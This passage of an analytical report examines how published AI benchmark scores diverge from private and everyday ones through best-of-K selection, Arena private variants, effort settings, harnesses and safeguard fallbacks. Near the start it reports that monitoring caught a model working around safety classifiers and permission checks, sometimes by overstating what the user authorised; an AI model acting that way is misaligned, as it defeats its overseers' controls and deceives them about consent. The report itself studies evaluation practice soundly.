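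The system prompt alone can change the result. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests with the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, and without a system prompt through its programming interface. The model handled the requests better with the prompt. Customers use the model both ways, so both results are valid, and the company needs both to decide how much protection to put in the prompt.

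Pilot use also reveals behaviour that a fixed test would miss. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so a test with a thousand items would probably contain no example.

Customers also run private trials, and some of the results become public. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes one customer reporting state-of-the-art results on its internal coding benchmarks and the legal AI company Harvey praising the model's work on complex legal tasks. Those customers presumably built their tests to decide whether to use the model, but OpenAI is using the results as advertising, and a launch page is unlikely to mention trials that went badly.

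### Lambert's account of the closed labs

In the RLHF Book, the online edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that leading labs pick a small number of tests to hill-climb on, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its scores. He says they publish results for the main public benchmarks once this work is done. In his lecture, he says labs prioritise about 50 tests. He thinks a good internal test is valuable mainly for its statistical power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real difference between two training runs. Labs modify or build tests to increase this power.

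Lambert helped build Olmo 3, so he knows firsthand how that team worked, and anyone can check the published noise figures. His account of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rests on his word, because he cites no document for the figure of 50 or for the claim that labs publish only a subset. The system cards are consistent with his account. They show that companies run many internal tests and report some of them, but not how the companies chose which tests to pursue during training.

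He is less certain about custom prompts. The RLHF Book mentions rumours that major labs use special prompts for important benchmarks such as the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. Later in the chapter, he writes that people in the field accept that frontier labs use small tricks to raise scores, and that one-off prompts are the most common explanation. He gives no more evidence for this stronger claim, so it is safer to treat the practice as a rumour.

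Lambert also points out that GSM8K and MATH come with their own training questions, which are good material for teaching a model mathematics. A lab that uses one of these benchmarks to track progress has a reason to leave those questions out of its training data, while a lab that doesn't can sensibly include them. Labs don't disclose which tests they hold out, so an outsider comparing two published scores can't tell whether both developers treated the benchmark the same way.

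### How private scores go wrong

Private scores can be inflated too, even though inflating them misleads only the developer. A team that has spent two months on a dataset wants it in the final mixture, so its members may try several settings and present the best, or argue for the benchmark on which their run looks good. No published study seems to measure how often this happens inside AI companies, but it would be surprising if it didn't happen. The *Olmo 3* developers had a partial safeguard, though they may have adopted it for other reasons. In midtraining, people explored individual data sources separately, and central tests then compared the combined mixtures, so a good result on one source didn't by itself decide whether that source was included.

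Launches add time pressure, and published cards contain mistakes. OpenAI released the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026 and corrected its scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, on September 22, after discovering that it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, because several figures named the wrong model of the two. Neither company blames a deadline, and nothing suggests that either mistake was deliberate. But since a misconfigured test got past the checks on a public document, similar errors must sometimes go unnoticed in internal spreadsheets that only a few people read.

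Developers can overfit to a test without meaning to. Each time they keep a change because it raised the score, the recipe becomes a little better suited to that test. After hundreds of such decisions, part of the gain may appear only on that test. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Olmo 3, reports setting some benchmarks aside for this reason and finding that most of the gains carried over to them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its tests of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. These precautions suggest that developers expect even a private test to become less reliable with repeated use.

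The way a company collects its questions can also make the new model look better than it is. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally good models each failed on a different tenth of all requests, a test made from the first model's failures would score the first at 0% and the second at 100%. Real models' failures overlap much more, but such a test still favors the new model. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its jailbreak prompts, which it designed to defeat earlier models. A company that wants an accurate comparison has to add new cases that neither model has influenced.

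Private scores can be wrong, and sometimes people inside the company want them to be. But when a team wins an internal comparison with an inflated score, the error hurts the company, which trains its next model on a worse recipe or gives its engineers a worse tool. The company therefore has a reason to catch the error, and it has the weights, the raw answers and the other runs to check against. When the company publishes an inflated score, it may gain customers and investors, while the error harms people who relied on the score and usually can't rerun the test under the same conditions. Developers want their private tests to be accurate, even when they fail to make them so, but they have a commercial interest in high launch scores, limited mainly by the risk that someone will show the scores to be wrong.

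## How publishing a score rewards picking the best setup

After training a model, a developer still has to decide how to test it before launch. The developer can reword the benchmark questions, change the reasoning setting, move the solved examples into earlier chat turns, or run the same test again. Each attempt produces a score, but the launch post usually reports only one. A simple mathematical model shows how much the developer gains by publishing the highest score.

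### Ten tries at one exam

Suppose the developer tries K configurations. Configuration i has a true score μᵢ, the average it would get over endless reruns, and one run of it gives

Xᵢ = μᵢ + σzᵢ

where σ is the standard deviation from run to run and zᵢ is random noise that follows a bell curve. The developer publishes the largest Xᵢ.

Assume for now that the configurations are equally good, so every μᵢ is the same. If there are two, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The gap between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 σ and an average size of 2σ/√π. Half the average gap is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. A developer who runs a test twice and publishes the better result will therefore overstate the true score by about 0.56 standard deviations on average.

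With more configurations, the expected excess is e_K × σ, where

e_K = ∫ z · K · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(K−1) dz

Here φ is the bell curve, and Φ(z) is the probability that one run's noise falls below z. The integral runs over all values of z and weights each by how likely it is to be the highest of K draws. The last two columns below use the run-to-run deviations that the Olmo 3 developers measured, 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU.

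| Configurations tried | Expected excess in standard deviations | Excess on GPQA, in points | Excess on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.3 | 0.49 |

Reporting the best of ten tries at GPQA raises a model's score by about 2.3 points, even though the model hasn't changed. Each further try adds less, so a developer can get most of the benefit without a huge search.

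The figures depend on the noise being independent between runs. If the noise is correlated, with correlation ρ between runs, the excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ). If the model always picks its most probable token, rerunning an identical setup should give nearly the same score, so only changing the setup can move it much. The figures also depend on K being fixed in advance. Someone who keeps trying until the score beats a rival's may inflate it by more than the table suggests.

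### Real gains and lucky ones

The least realistic assumption is that all the setups are equally good. In Parupudi's study, even the steadiest model's score varied by more than 18 points between setups, with no random sampling.

Suppose instead that the true scores also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of τ across setups. The best published score then exceeds the average setup's true score by e_K × √(τ² + σ²) on average. A share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that excess is real, and the rest is luck. With τ at 3 points, σ at 1.48 and ten tries, the developer publishes a score about 5.1 points above average, of which 4.1 points are real and 1.0 is luck. Real differences between setups therefore increase the true gain from searching and reduce the part of the published score that is due to luck.

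The published score misleads nobody as long as the developer ships the winning setup to users and describes it in the launch post. Finding a better system prompt and making it the default is ordinary engineering, and the score then measures the product people get.

The developer may instead publish the score of a setup that its users don't get. Rerunning that setup will reproduce the score, so an outsider has to test the product itself to find the difference.

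A lucky score, by contrast, tends to fall when someone runs the test again, even if the setup is exactly what users get. One rerun will rarely prove that a score was lucky, because an excess of 2.3 points on GPQA Diamond is well inside the six-point margin of error. The pattern would be easier to see over twenty benchmarks, where most of the scores would drop a little.

### The same ten scores in an internal meeting

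Suppose the ten scores belong to ten training recipes, and the developer is privately choosing one for its next large run. The developer's gain depends on the true quality of the recipe it picks. If the recipes are equally good, it gains nothing from the apparent lead of 2.3 points. If they differ as in the example above, it gains 4.1 points rather than 5.1, and it would be wise to rerun the top few recipes before committing the GPUs.

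In a launch post, a developer benefits from the published score itself, including any part due to luck. Rerunning the winning setup would, on average, lower the score by the whole lucky part, so a developer that cared only about the launch would prefer not to rerun it. A developer choosing a recipe will repeat runs to reduce σ, but one publishing the best of ten scores gets a larger excess from a noisier test.

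This argument about incentives doesn't show that any particular company behaves this way. A developer may well average many runs before publishing. But the argument explains how the same model's score for a meeting could differ from its score for a launch without anyone altering a result.

### The better of two formats

*Gaperon* openly reports the higher of a model's two scores on each task, one with the chat template and one without. To test with the template, the developers first had to write extra tasks for lm-evaluation-harness, because some standard ones did not natively support chat-formatted testing.

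If the two formats were equally good and their noise independent, the rule would add 0.56 standard deviations to each score. The actual figure is probably smaller, since both formats use the same questions and so share some of their noise. The developers applied the rule to the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and other models in their comparison as well as to their own, which removes the most obvious unfairness. These scores are still risky to compare with ones from a paper that tested each model once.

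The rule causes a less obvious problem when someone averages the results. A model's row may contain a template score for one task and a plain-text score for another, and the results tables don't show which format produced each score. The average of these higher scores is at least as high as the average in either format alone. If the template raises a model's score by five points on half its tasks and lowers it by five on the other half, the model's reported average is 2.5 points higher than a user would get by using either format for every task.

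The rule is reasonable for a research comparison because the developers disclosed it. If a company used the same rule in a launch post without disclosing it, it would be publishing scores for a configuration that doesn't exist.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The best evidence about selection comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a public leaderboard that ran private tests for developers. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into a score for each model. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of votes against the other model, excluding ties.

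Developers could also enter unreleased models under false names, see how they scored and decide which one to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined this practice by collecting samples of the arena's battles from January to March 2025. It identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's launch, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 in total, including those on the arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. No academic lab had a private variant in the sample.

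The samples showed how many models each company was testing but not the models' final scores, so *The Leaderboard Illusion* used a simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing. It drew variants from a family with an average true score of 1200, simulated the battles and recorded the best score. With 20 variants, the best score was about 50 points higher than with no private testing. (A summary in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the detailed account.) Another simulation showed that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer could test many variants and pick the best.

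The paper also tested the effect on the real arena with models from the company Cohere. Two identical entries of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a reported uncertainty of about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The result matches the best-of-two calculation, and the benefit is modest because the higher score is only 8.5 points above the average of the two.

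Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Both had been finalists in Cohere's internal selection, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. By the same calculation, noise alone would produce a 38-point gap about 3% of the time, so some of the difference is probably real. But the paper calls these figures the extreme ends of the two models' scores, which may exaggerate the gap.

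Private testing can also provide training data. Testing three variants instead of one raised the share of arena prompts that Cohere collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of training data, the paper reports that replacing other examples with arena conversations improved a model's results by up to 112% in relative terms on ArenaHard, an automated test built from arena prompts. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

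### How much of it was luck

LMArena, which runs the arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation's spread of scores was chosen arbitrarily and determines the result. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the identical Aya models had overlapping confidence intervals. ArenaHard, it added, uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so a gain there isn't a gain on the arena.

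Under the formula above, a gain of 11 points from fifty tries implies a standard deviation of about 5 points between scores, and a gain of 50 points from twenty tries implies about 27. LMArena seems to be counting only the random variation in the votes, while the simulation describes a family of variants, some of which may really be better than others.

LMArena regards the real part of the gain as a benefit because the arena helps developers find their best models. That is fair if the developer releases the model it tested and the arena's voters want what other users want. The objection about overlapping intervals is weaker. Everyone agrees that the two Aya-Vision-8B entries were equally good, and the experiment was meant to show that a developer could still publish the higher score.

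LMArena's strongest argument is that its scores keep changing. New visitors vote on a model after its release, and their votes are independent of the luck that got it selected. If 3,000 votes produced an 11-point excess and LMArena then added 3,000 new votes with equal weight, the excess would fall to about 5.5 points. A score in a developer's launch post stays the same unless somebody repeats the test and people notice.

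The two sides also disagree about whether developers had equal access. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an undisclosed arrangement for a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, and a later copy of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* does include that permission. A small lab might not have realised from the earlier rules that it could enter a dozen versions of one model.

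### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's best-known arena score had a bigger problem than luck, which fades as new votes arrive. On April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* introduced Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. The post advertised the model's ratio of performance to cost and cited an LMArena score of 1417, which it attributed to "an experimental chat version". That version entered the leaderboard in second place.

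The phrase was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how the experimental version differed from the one they could download. A few days later, LMArena explained in a statement, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer and that the company's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the arena and promised to change its policy.

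By April 12, the standard Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The article reports that neighbouring models often have nearly the same score, so the drop in rank may exaggerate the drop in quality, and that some widely used Anthropic models ranked below older systems. A low arena rank doesn't prove that a model is bad at other work.

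Even so, luck is a poor explanation for the fall. Choosing the best of 27 equally good variants adds about two standard deviations to the top score, which is only 10 points at the noise level that LMArena's estimate implies. Meta had tested and advertised a version adapted to the human judges, and that version might well have scored 1417 again if rerun.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had done almost no work on Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been describing what colleagues told him. If he is right, no single model achieved all the launch results. An average of *Gaperon*'s maxima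 has the same flaw, but *Gaperon* disclosed it and the Llama 4 launch did not.

### What the arena allows now

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed banning developers from retracting scores once they submit a model. Under this ban, a company that tested 27 variants would have to show all 27 results. Readers could then see how many variants the company tried to get its best score and how much the scores varied.

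A ban would have drawbacks. Developers use early trials to find faults, and some would stop submitting experimental models if every poor result became public. They could also look for the best model in-house, using their own staff or an AI judge to imitate the arena's voters, and submit only the winner. The ban would still stop developers from exploiting luck in the arena's own votes, because each model they submitted would get one public score.

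Arena did not adopt the ban for unreleased models. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the vote is complete. The policy doesn't require Arena to publish how many variants a company tried.

The rules for models that reach the public are stricter. Once a test of a publicly available model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score. The model must stay accessible for at least 30 days after launch. A developer that wants a leaderboard score shortly before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. These conditions directly address what happened with Maverick.

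To deal with luck, Arena marks an anonymously tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this label to September 18, 2025. Arena originally planned to apply the label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers every anonymously tested model that later becomes public, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

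Arena's policy is less clear about system prompts. The April 30, 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed developers to choose a system prompt when testing a public model. The current version omits that sentence but doesn't forbid the practice. Even if the tested and public models had identical weights, a special prompt could recreate the Maverick problem on a smaller scale. Arena does list some models separately by reasoning setting, and some coding models by harness, which helps readers see part of the configuration.

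Even if all these rules work as intended, a developer can still enter ten variants, learn which one voters prefer and release it. Its score will be accurate, and users will get the model that earned it. But if another variant was better at tasks the arena's visitors rarely bring, such as long legal documents or a less common language, some users will have a worse model because the developer chose the one that ranked higher, and no disclosure of settings would reveal this.

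### When the developer can't see the test coming

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), study this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. There is a large set of tasks, each with a weight μ(f) for how much it matters to society. A model θ scores f(θ) on task f, and the evaluator wants to maximise the weighted average

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ)

Neither player knows every task. The developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't, since large companies can afford extensive private test suites. The evaluator moves first by publishing the scoring rule and the method for choosing the test tasks. The developer then chooses a model. Finally, the evaluator draws any tasks that are chosen at random and publishes the score, which is the developer's entire payoff.

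If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that omits some tasks, the developer has no reason to care about the missing ones. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such test, there is some set of tasks and weights for which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. Their summary, that a fixed test necessarily leads to a worse outcome, is slightly stronger than what they prove, because a developer that improves its model at mathematics may happen to improve it at everything else too.

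Their remedy is to keep the choice of task secret. If the evaluator will draw one task at random after the developer has committed to a model, the developer maximises its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most

4B × TV(μ, π)

where B is the largest difference any task can show between two models, π is the developer's belief about which task will come up, and TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones with no overlap. If the developer's belief matches what matters to society, the loss is zero. The guarantee weakens quickly, however. No choice of model can cost more than B in the first place, so the bound tells us nothing once the distance reaches a quarter.

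Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a weekly leaderboard reveals some of its tasks each round and the developer learns what the evaluator tends to ask. Using fewer tasks per round slows this down but makes the scores noisier. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can restore the incentive by continually finding and adding neglected tasks. They illustrate this with a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions, in which the evaluator initially knows about only four of eight underlying skills. The loss from leaked information keeps growing unless the evaluator adds new tasks, in which case it peaks and then declines. Even that peak is only around 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

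The game is about what a developer trains for, and only part of it applies to choosing a configuration. The payoff fits well, since the developer cares about the published score. The order of the first two moves also fits, because a developer choosing a prompt for GPQA already knows the questions and the scoring rule. One can also treat each combination of questions and format as a separate task, so that an evaluator could draw the prompt format at random after receiving the model, perhaps from a list like Parupudi's 26 configurations. The developer would then have a reason to make the model reliable in all of them instead of tuning it for one.

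Two other assumptions of the game don't fit a developer picking among configurations. In the game, a score on a task is the model's true average, so a lucky run can't happen. The developer in the game also commits to one model before the draw and has to accept the result, whereas a developer picking among configurations finishes the model, collects several scores and then decides which to publish.

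Because of this difference, random testing could reward developers for repeating the test. Suppose a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each test uses one random task. A developer that ran the test ten times in private and published only the best result would gain about 15 points from luck alone. Averaging 25 tasks per test would cut the gain to about 3 points, but would also reveal more tasks. Random testing therefore needs a rule that gives each model one attempt or makes every attempt public. Arena has such a rule for public models, whose tests nobody can stop, but not for the unreleased variants that developers choose from.

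## Which settings stand behind published scores

Arena's rule that the tested and released versions must match doesn't cover scores in a company's own launch post. For those scores, the company decides which version of the model to run, how much reasoning to allow, which harness to use and how many attempts to average. Readers can take those decisions into account only if the company reports them.

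### Two launches in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Like the 5.1 pair, they are one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The launch included a table of fourteen benchmarks, which Vonk (2026) reviewed in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*. In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the figures in the Fable column are for Mythos, and the table lists Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". Seven rows have no figure for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon.

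Testing Mythos on those rows is defensible if the aim is to measure what the model can do. But someone who uses the Fable column to choose a model for security work will see scores that the public model may not reach.

In its system card for the previous version, Anthropic took most figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. A single row can therefore contain scores produced with different harnesses.

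OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists some of the comparisons, several of which include cost alongside the score. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, Sol came within half a point of Astra's score at about a fifth of the cost.

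The table below compares settings on FrontierCode 2.0 and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests models on command-line tasks. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores for models from the first half of 2026, using system cards and launch materials. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the usual settings in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the settings for an independent run.

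| Benchmark | Model | Score | Settings given for the score | How ordinary use differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | Maximum effort, default sampling, average of five trials | Access is restricted |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | The same, with a weaker model taking over in 20.9% of trials | Users may choose a lower effort |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | OpenAI's Codex CLI as the harness | Some users work in another harness |
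| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, independent run | 85.0% | Maximum effort, default sampling, up to 128,000 output tokens, weaker models as a fallback | Users may choose a lower effort |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.3% | High effort | Users can choose this setting |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | Xhigh effort, one level above High | Users can choose this setting |
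| FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | The model's best result | Anthropic recommends medium effort for most tasks |

Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points, which is too little to rank them if the harnesses differed, as they probably did. Agentpedia, an unofficial reference site, lists Anthropic's harness as mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that evaluators often use to compare models under the same conditions, while OpenAI used its own product.

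### Effort and system prompts

Anthropic published Fable 5.2's FrontierCode results at two effort levels. At Xhigh, Fable scores 49.1%, which is 3.6 points ahead of the best Opus 5.5 result. At High, one level lower, it roughly ties with that Opus result, for about half the cost per task according to Anthropic. A reader who sees only the 49.1% would not know that Fable's lead depends on the effort setting.

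Higher effort can be expensive. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, had Astra draw a pelican on a bicycle at different effort levels. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at High, 17.70 at Xhigh and 88.71 at Max. He made only one drawing at each level, but the almost eightfold difference in price between High and Max suggests why few people would use Max all day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, and that anyone considering Max should probably move to a bigger model instead. In June, Anthropic usually tested its models at maximum effort, so those scores come from a setting the company wouldn't now suggest for ordinary work.

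More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which the model "performed best" on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from max to high. Anthropic must have tried at least two levels to know which was best, a small case of picking the best setup that it disclosed in the card.

Some comparisons also mix effort levels. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% at high effort on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol at max. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, it reports Opus 5's leading score of 43.5% at max effort. Someone may have chosen the level that scored better on each test, but cost is an equally good explanation, since the ARC-AGI-3 run cost $20,700 even at high effort.

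Independent testers also favour high effort. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 at max effort, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra with Gemini 4 Carbon and Opus 5.5 "at their top effort settings". High effort therefore widens the gap between published scores and everyday use, but not necessarily the gap between developers' and independent testers' scores.

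System prompts are harder to compare. Mowshowitz links to what is said to be Fable 5.2's system prompt, which is 950,000 characters long, about the length of a long novel. API customers can use the model without one. Epoch AI found that simple-evals, OpenAI's public evaluation code, uses different system prompts for different models. GPT-3.5 through GPT-4.1 get "You are a helpful assistant", reasoning models get no system prompt, and two older Claude models get a long one. Each choice may suit its model, but it means that models in the same table are tested with different prompts.

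### Three scores from one run

Fable 5's safeguards create a problem that older benchmarks didn't have. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, and the user got either a refusal or an answer from a weaker model, Opus 4.8.

Digital Applied, following the system card, attributes Fable 5's deficit against Mythos 5 to these substitutions. The deficit is 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole benchmark, 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so using it in a random fifth of the trials should have lowered the score by only about 1.1 points. The flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8, or it may have had trouble continuing another model's half-finished work. Chance could also account for some of the difference.

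Vals AI ran into the same safeguards with Fable 5.1 and let Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 take over. The system scored 85.02% (227 of 267), including 16 successes on the 23 tasks that used a fallback. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the score to 79.03% (211 of 267). Another evaluator might exclude them, which gives 86.5% (211 of 244). These three scores come from the same results but differ by as much as 7.4 points.

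All three rules are useful. The 85% applies to a user whose software switches models automatically, and the 79% is closer to what a user who gets refusals would experience. The 86.5% comes nearest to measuring Fable itself, though on a slightly different exam. Leaderboards also use the rule behind the 86.5%. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and noted that Fable's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. The lead could be larger or smaller on a common set of tasks, depending on how hard those nine were.

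The safeguards also make Anthropic's own figures harder to check. Anthropic can run the model without them, but most outsiders can't. Several independent organisations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, and some held back their private questions because Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

### Harnesses and interfaces

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness made "up to an 11% difference" for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

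These figures are probably percentage points, because the benchmark's scores are already percentages, but they could be relative differences. If a model scores 60% in one harness, a gain of 11 points takes it to 71%, while a relative gain of 11% takes it to about 67%. "Up to" means these are the largest differences found, so a typical difference must be smaller. They are an upper limit on what a developer could gain by choosing among the harnesses, not evidence that any developer did so.

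Epoch describes two sensible policies. Evaluators who want to compare models can run them all in a standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent. Those who want to measure the most a model can do have to use a leading product, such as Claude Code. Epoch warns that tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning it to the test. But a developer's own harness may also be the one its customers use, and then the tailored score reflects the deployed configuration more closely than the standard score does.

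Launch posts can report settings well. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic said Fable 5.2 outperformed other frontier models on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and specified that those models ran on the same harness. A reader still doesn't know how much that harness suits Claude, but the rivals' scores weren't taken from runs on other harnesses.

The interface a program uses to reach the model can matter as much. Epoch reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's Chat Completions. In tau-bench, the model under test handles requests from a user played by a second model. OpenAI reported a much smaller effect, up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, from using its newer Responses interface.

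A likely reason for such gaps is that some interfaces drop a model's earlier reasoning between turns. An outside evaluator who uses the common interface for every model, to be fair, could then get a far lower score than MiniMax published, without either of them having done anything wrong.

Sometimes the set of questions differs too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models, citing infrastructure challenges. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on whether it failed or solved all of the missing 23, so the omission could have raised its score by at most 3.2 points. The explanation is believable because software environments for these tests are hard to maintain, as Epoch says. But an outsider would need the list of missing problems to check whether they were harder than average.

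### When outsiders run the same test

Epoch writes that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond match the results of independent runs. This is evidence against a general habit of exaggeration, since independent testers should keep getting lower scores if developers routinely used settings nobody else could match. However, GPQA Diamond is the benchmark where exaggeration would be hardest to arrange, because it has no tools and little for a harness to do, and hardest to detect, because its margin of error would hide a difference of two or three points.

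Vellum, a company that sells AI development software, compares two scores for Opus 5 on an agentic benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, in which a model carries out a scientific investigation in a terminal. Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's setup and 30.0% on the public leaderboard, which used the Claude Code harness and three trials per task. Anthropic's figure is the lower one, but the difference is well within the standard error of about four points. Launch tables usually include an older model for comparison, however, and here Opus 5 was the older model, listed next to Fable 5.1 with 52.6%, and a company has less reason to raise the score of a model it wants customers to replace.

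An outsider's lower score may be the outsider's own fault. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies and found that every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. Others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, and gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 to do the test properly. A reasoning setting sent through an intermediary didn't reach Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts also did noticeably worse with newer models, which evaluators are under pressure to test quickly. A score from launch week can therefore be too low because of problems that are fixed a month later.

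Developers know how to run their own models and have good reason to avoid such mistakes in a launch post. They also want to show the model at its best, which is legitimate to measure. Some details are probably missing because of deadlines, since the people who know the settings are busy releasing the product. These explanations account for most of the gaps between developers' and outsiders' scores at least as well as deliberate selection does. Readers would need to know the settings that both developers and outsiders used to tell which explanation is right.

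### How often anyone records the settings

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information is public. They merged results from 30 organisations into one database, which holds about 102,000 scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Some entries came from the output of evaluation programs such as lm-evaluation-harness, and others from leaderboards or volunteers.

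In their test of reproducibility, a program checks whether the entry for an ordinary benchmark gives the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For an agentic benchmark, it also checks for the harness, an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Every agentic entry lacked both the plan and the limits.

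The database had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, developers' entries filled in 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for third parties' entries.

A blank field shows only that the setting didn't reach the database, so even a difference that stark doesn't prove secrecy. Reuel and colleagues say the evaluator may have chosen to leave the setting out, or nobody may have captured it. Evaluation programs record settings automatically, so results that arrive through them should have fuller entries than results copied from a launch table, even if the developer explained everything in a system card. Anthropic's card for Fable 5, for instance, gives the effort level, the sampling policy and the number of trials, but if a volunteer copied only the scores, the entry would include none of that. A setting reported as "default sampling"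 might also leave the temperature field blank, since it isn't a number.

The check also has loose requirements for the settings that matter most to a reasoning model. The database has fields for the prompt template and the reasoning setting, but an entry for an ordinary benchmark passes with just a temperature and a token limit, so a developer could pass without reporting whether the model ran at low or maximum effort.

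Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party, usually someone other than the developer. Results that only the developer reported made up 15.1% of the agentic category, where the choice of harness can change a score the most, compared with 12.5% of the general category and 0.8% of the safety category.

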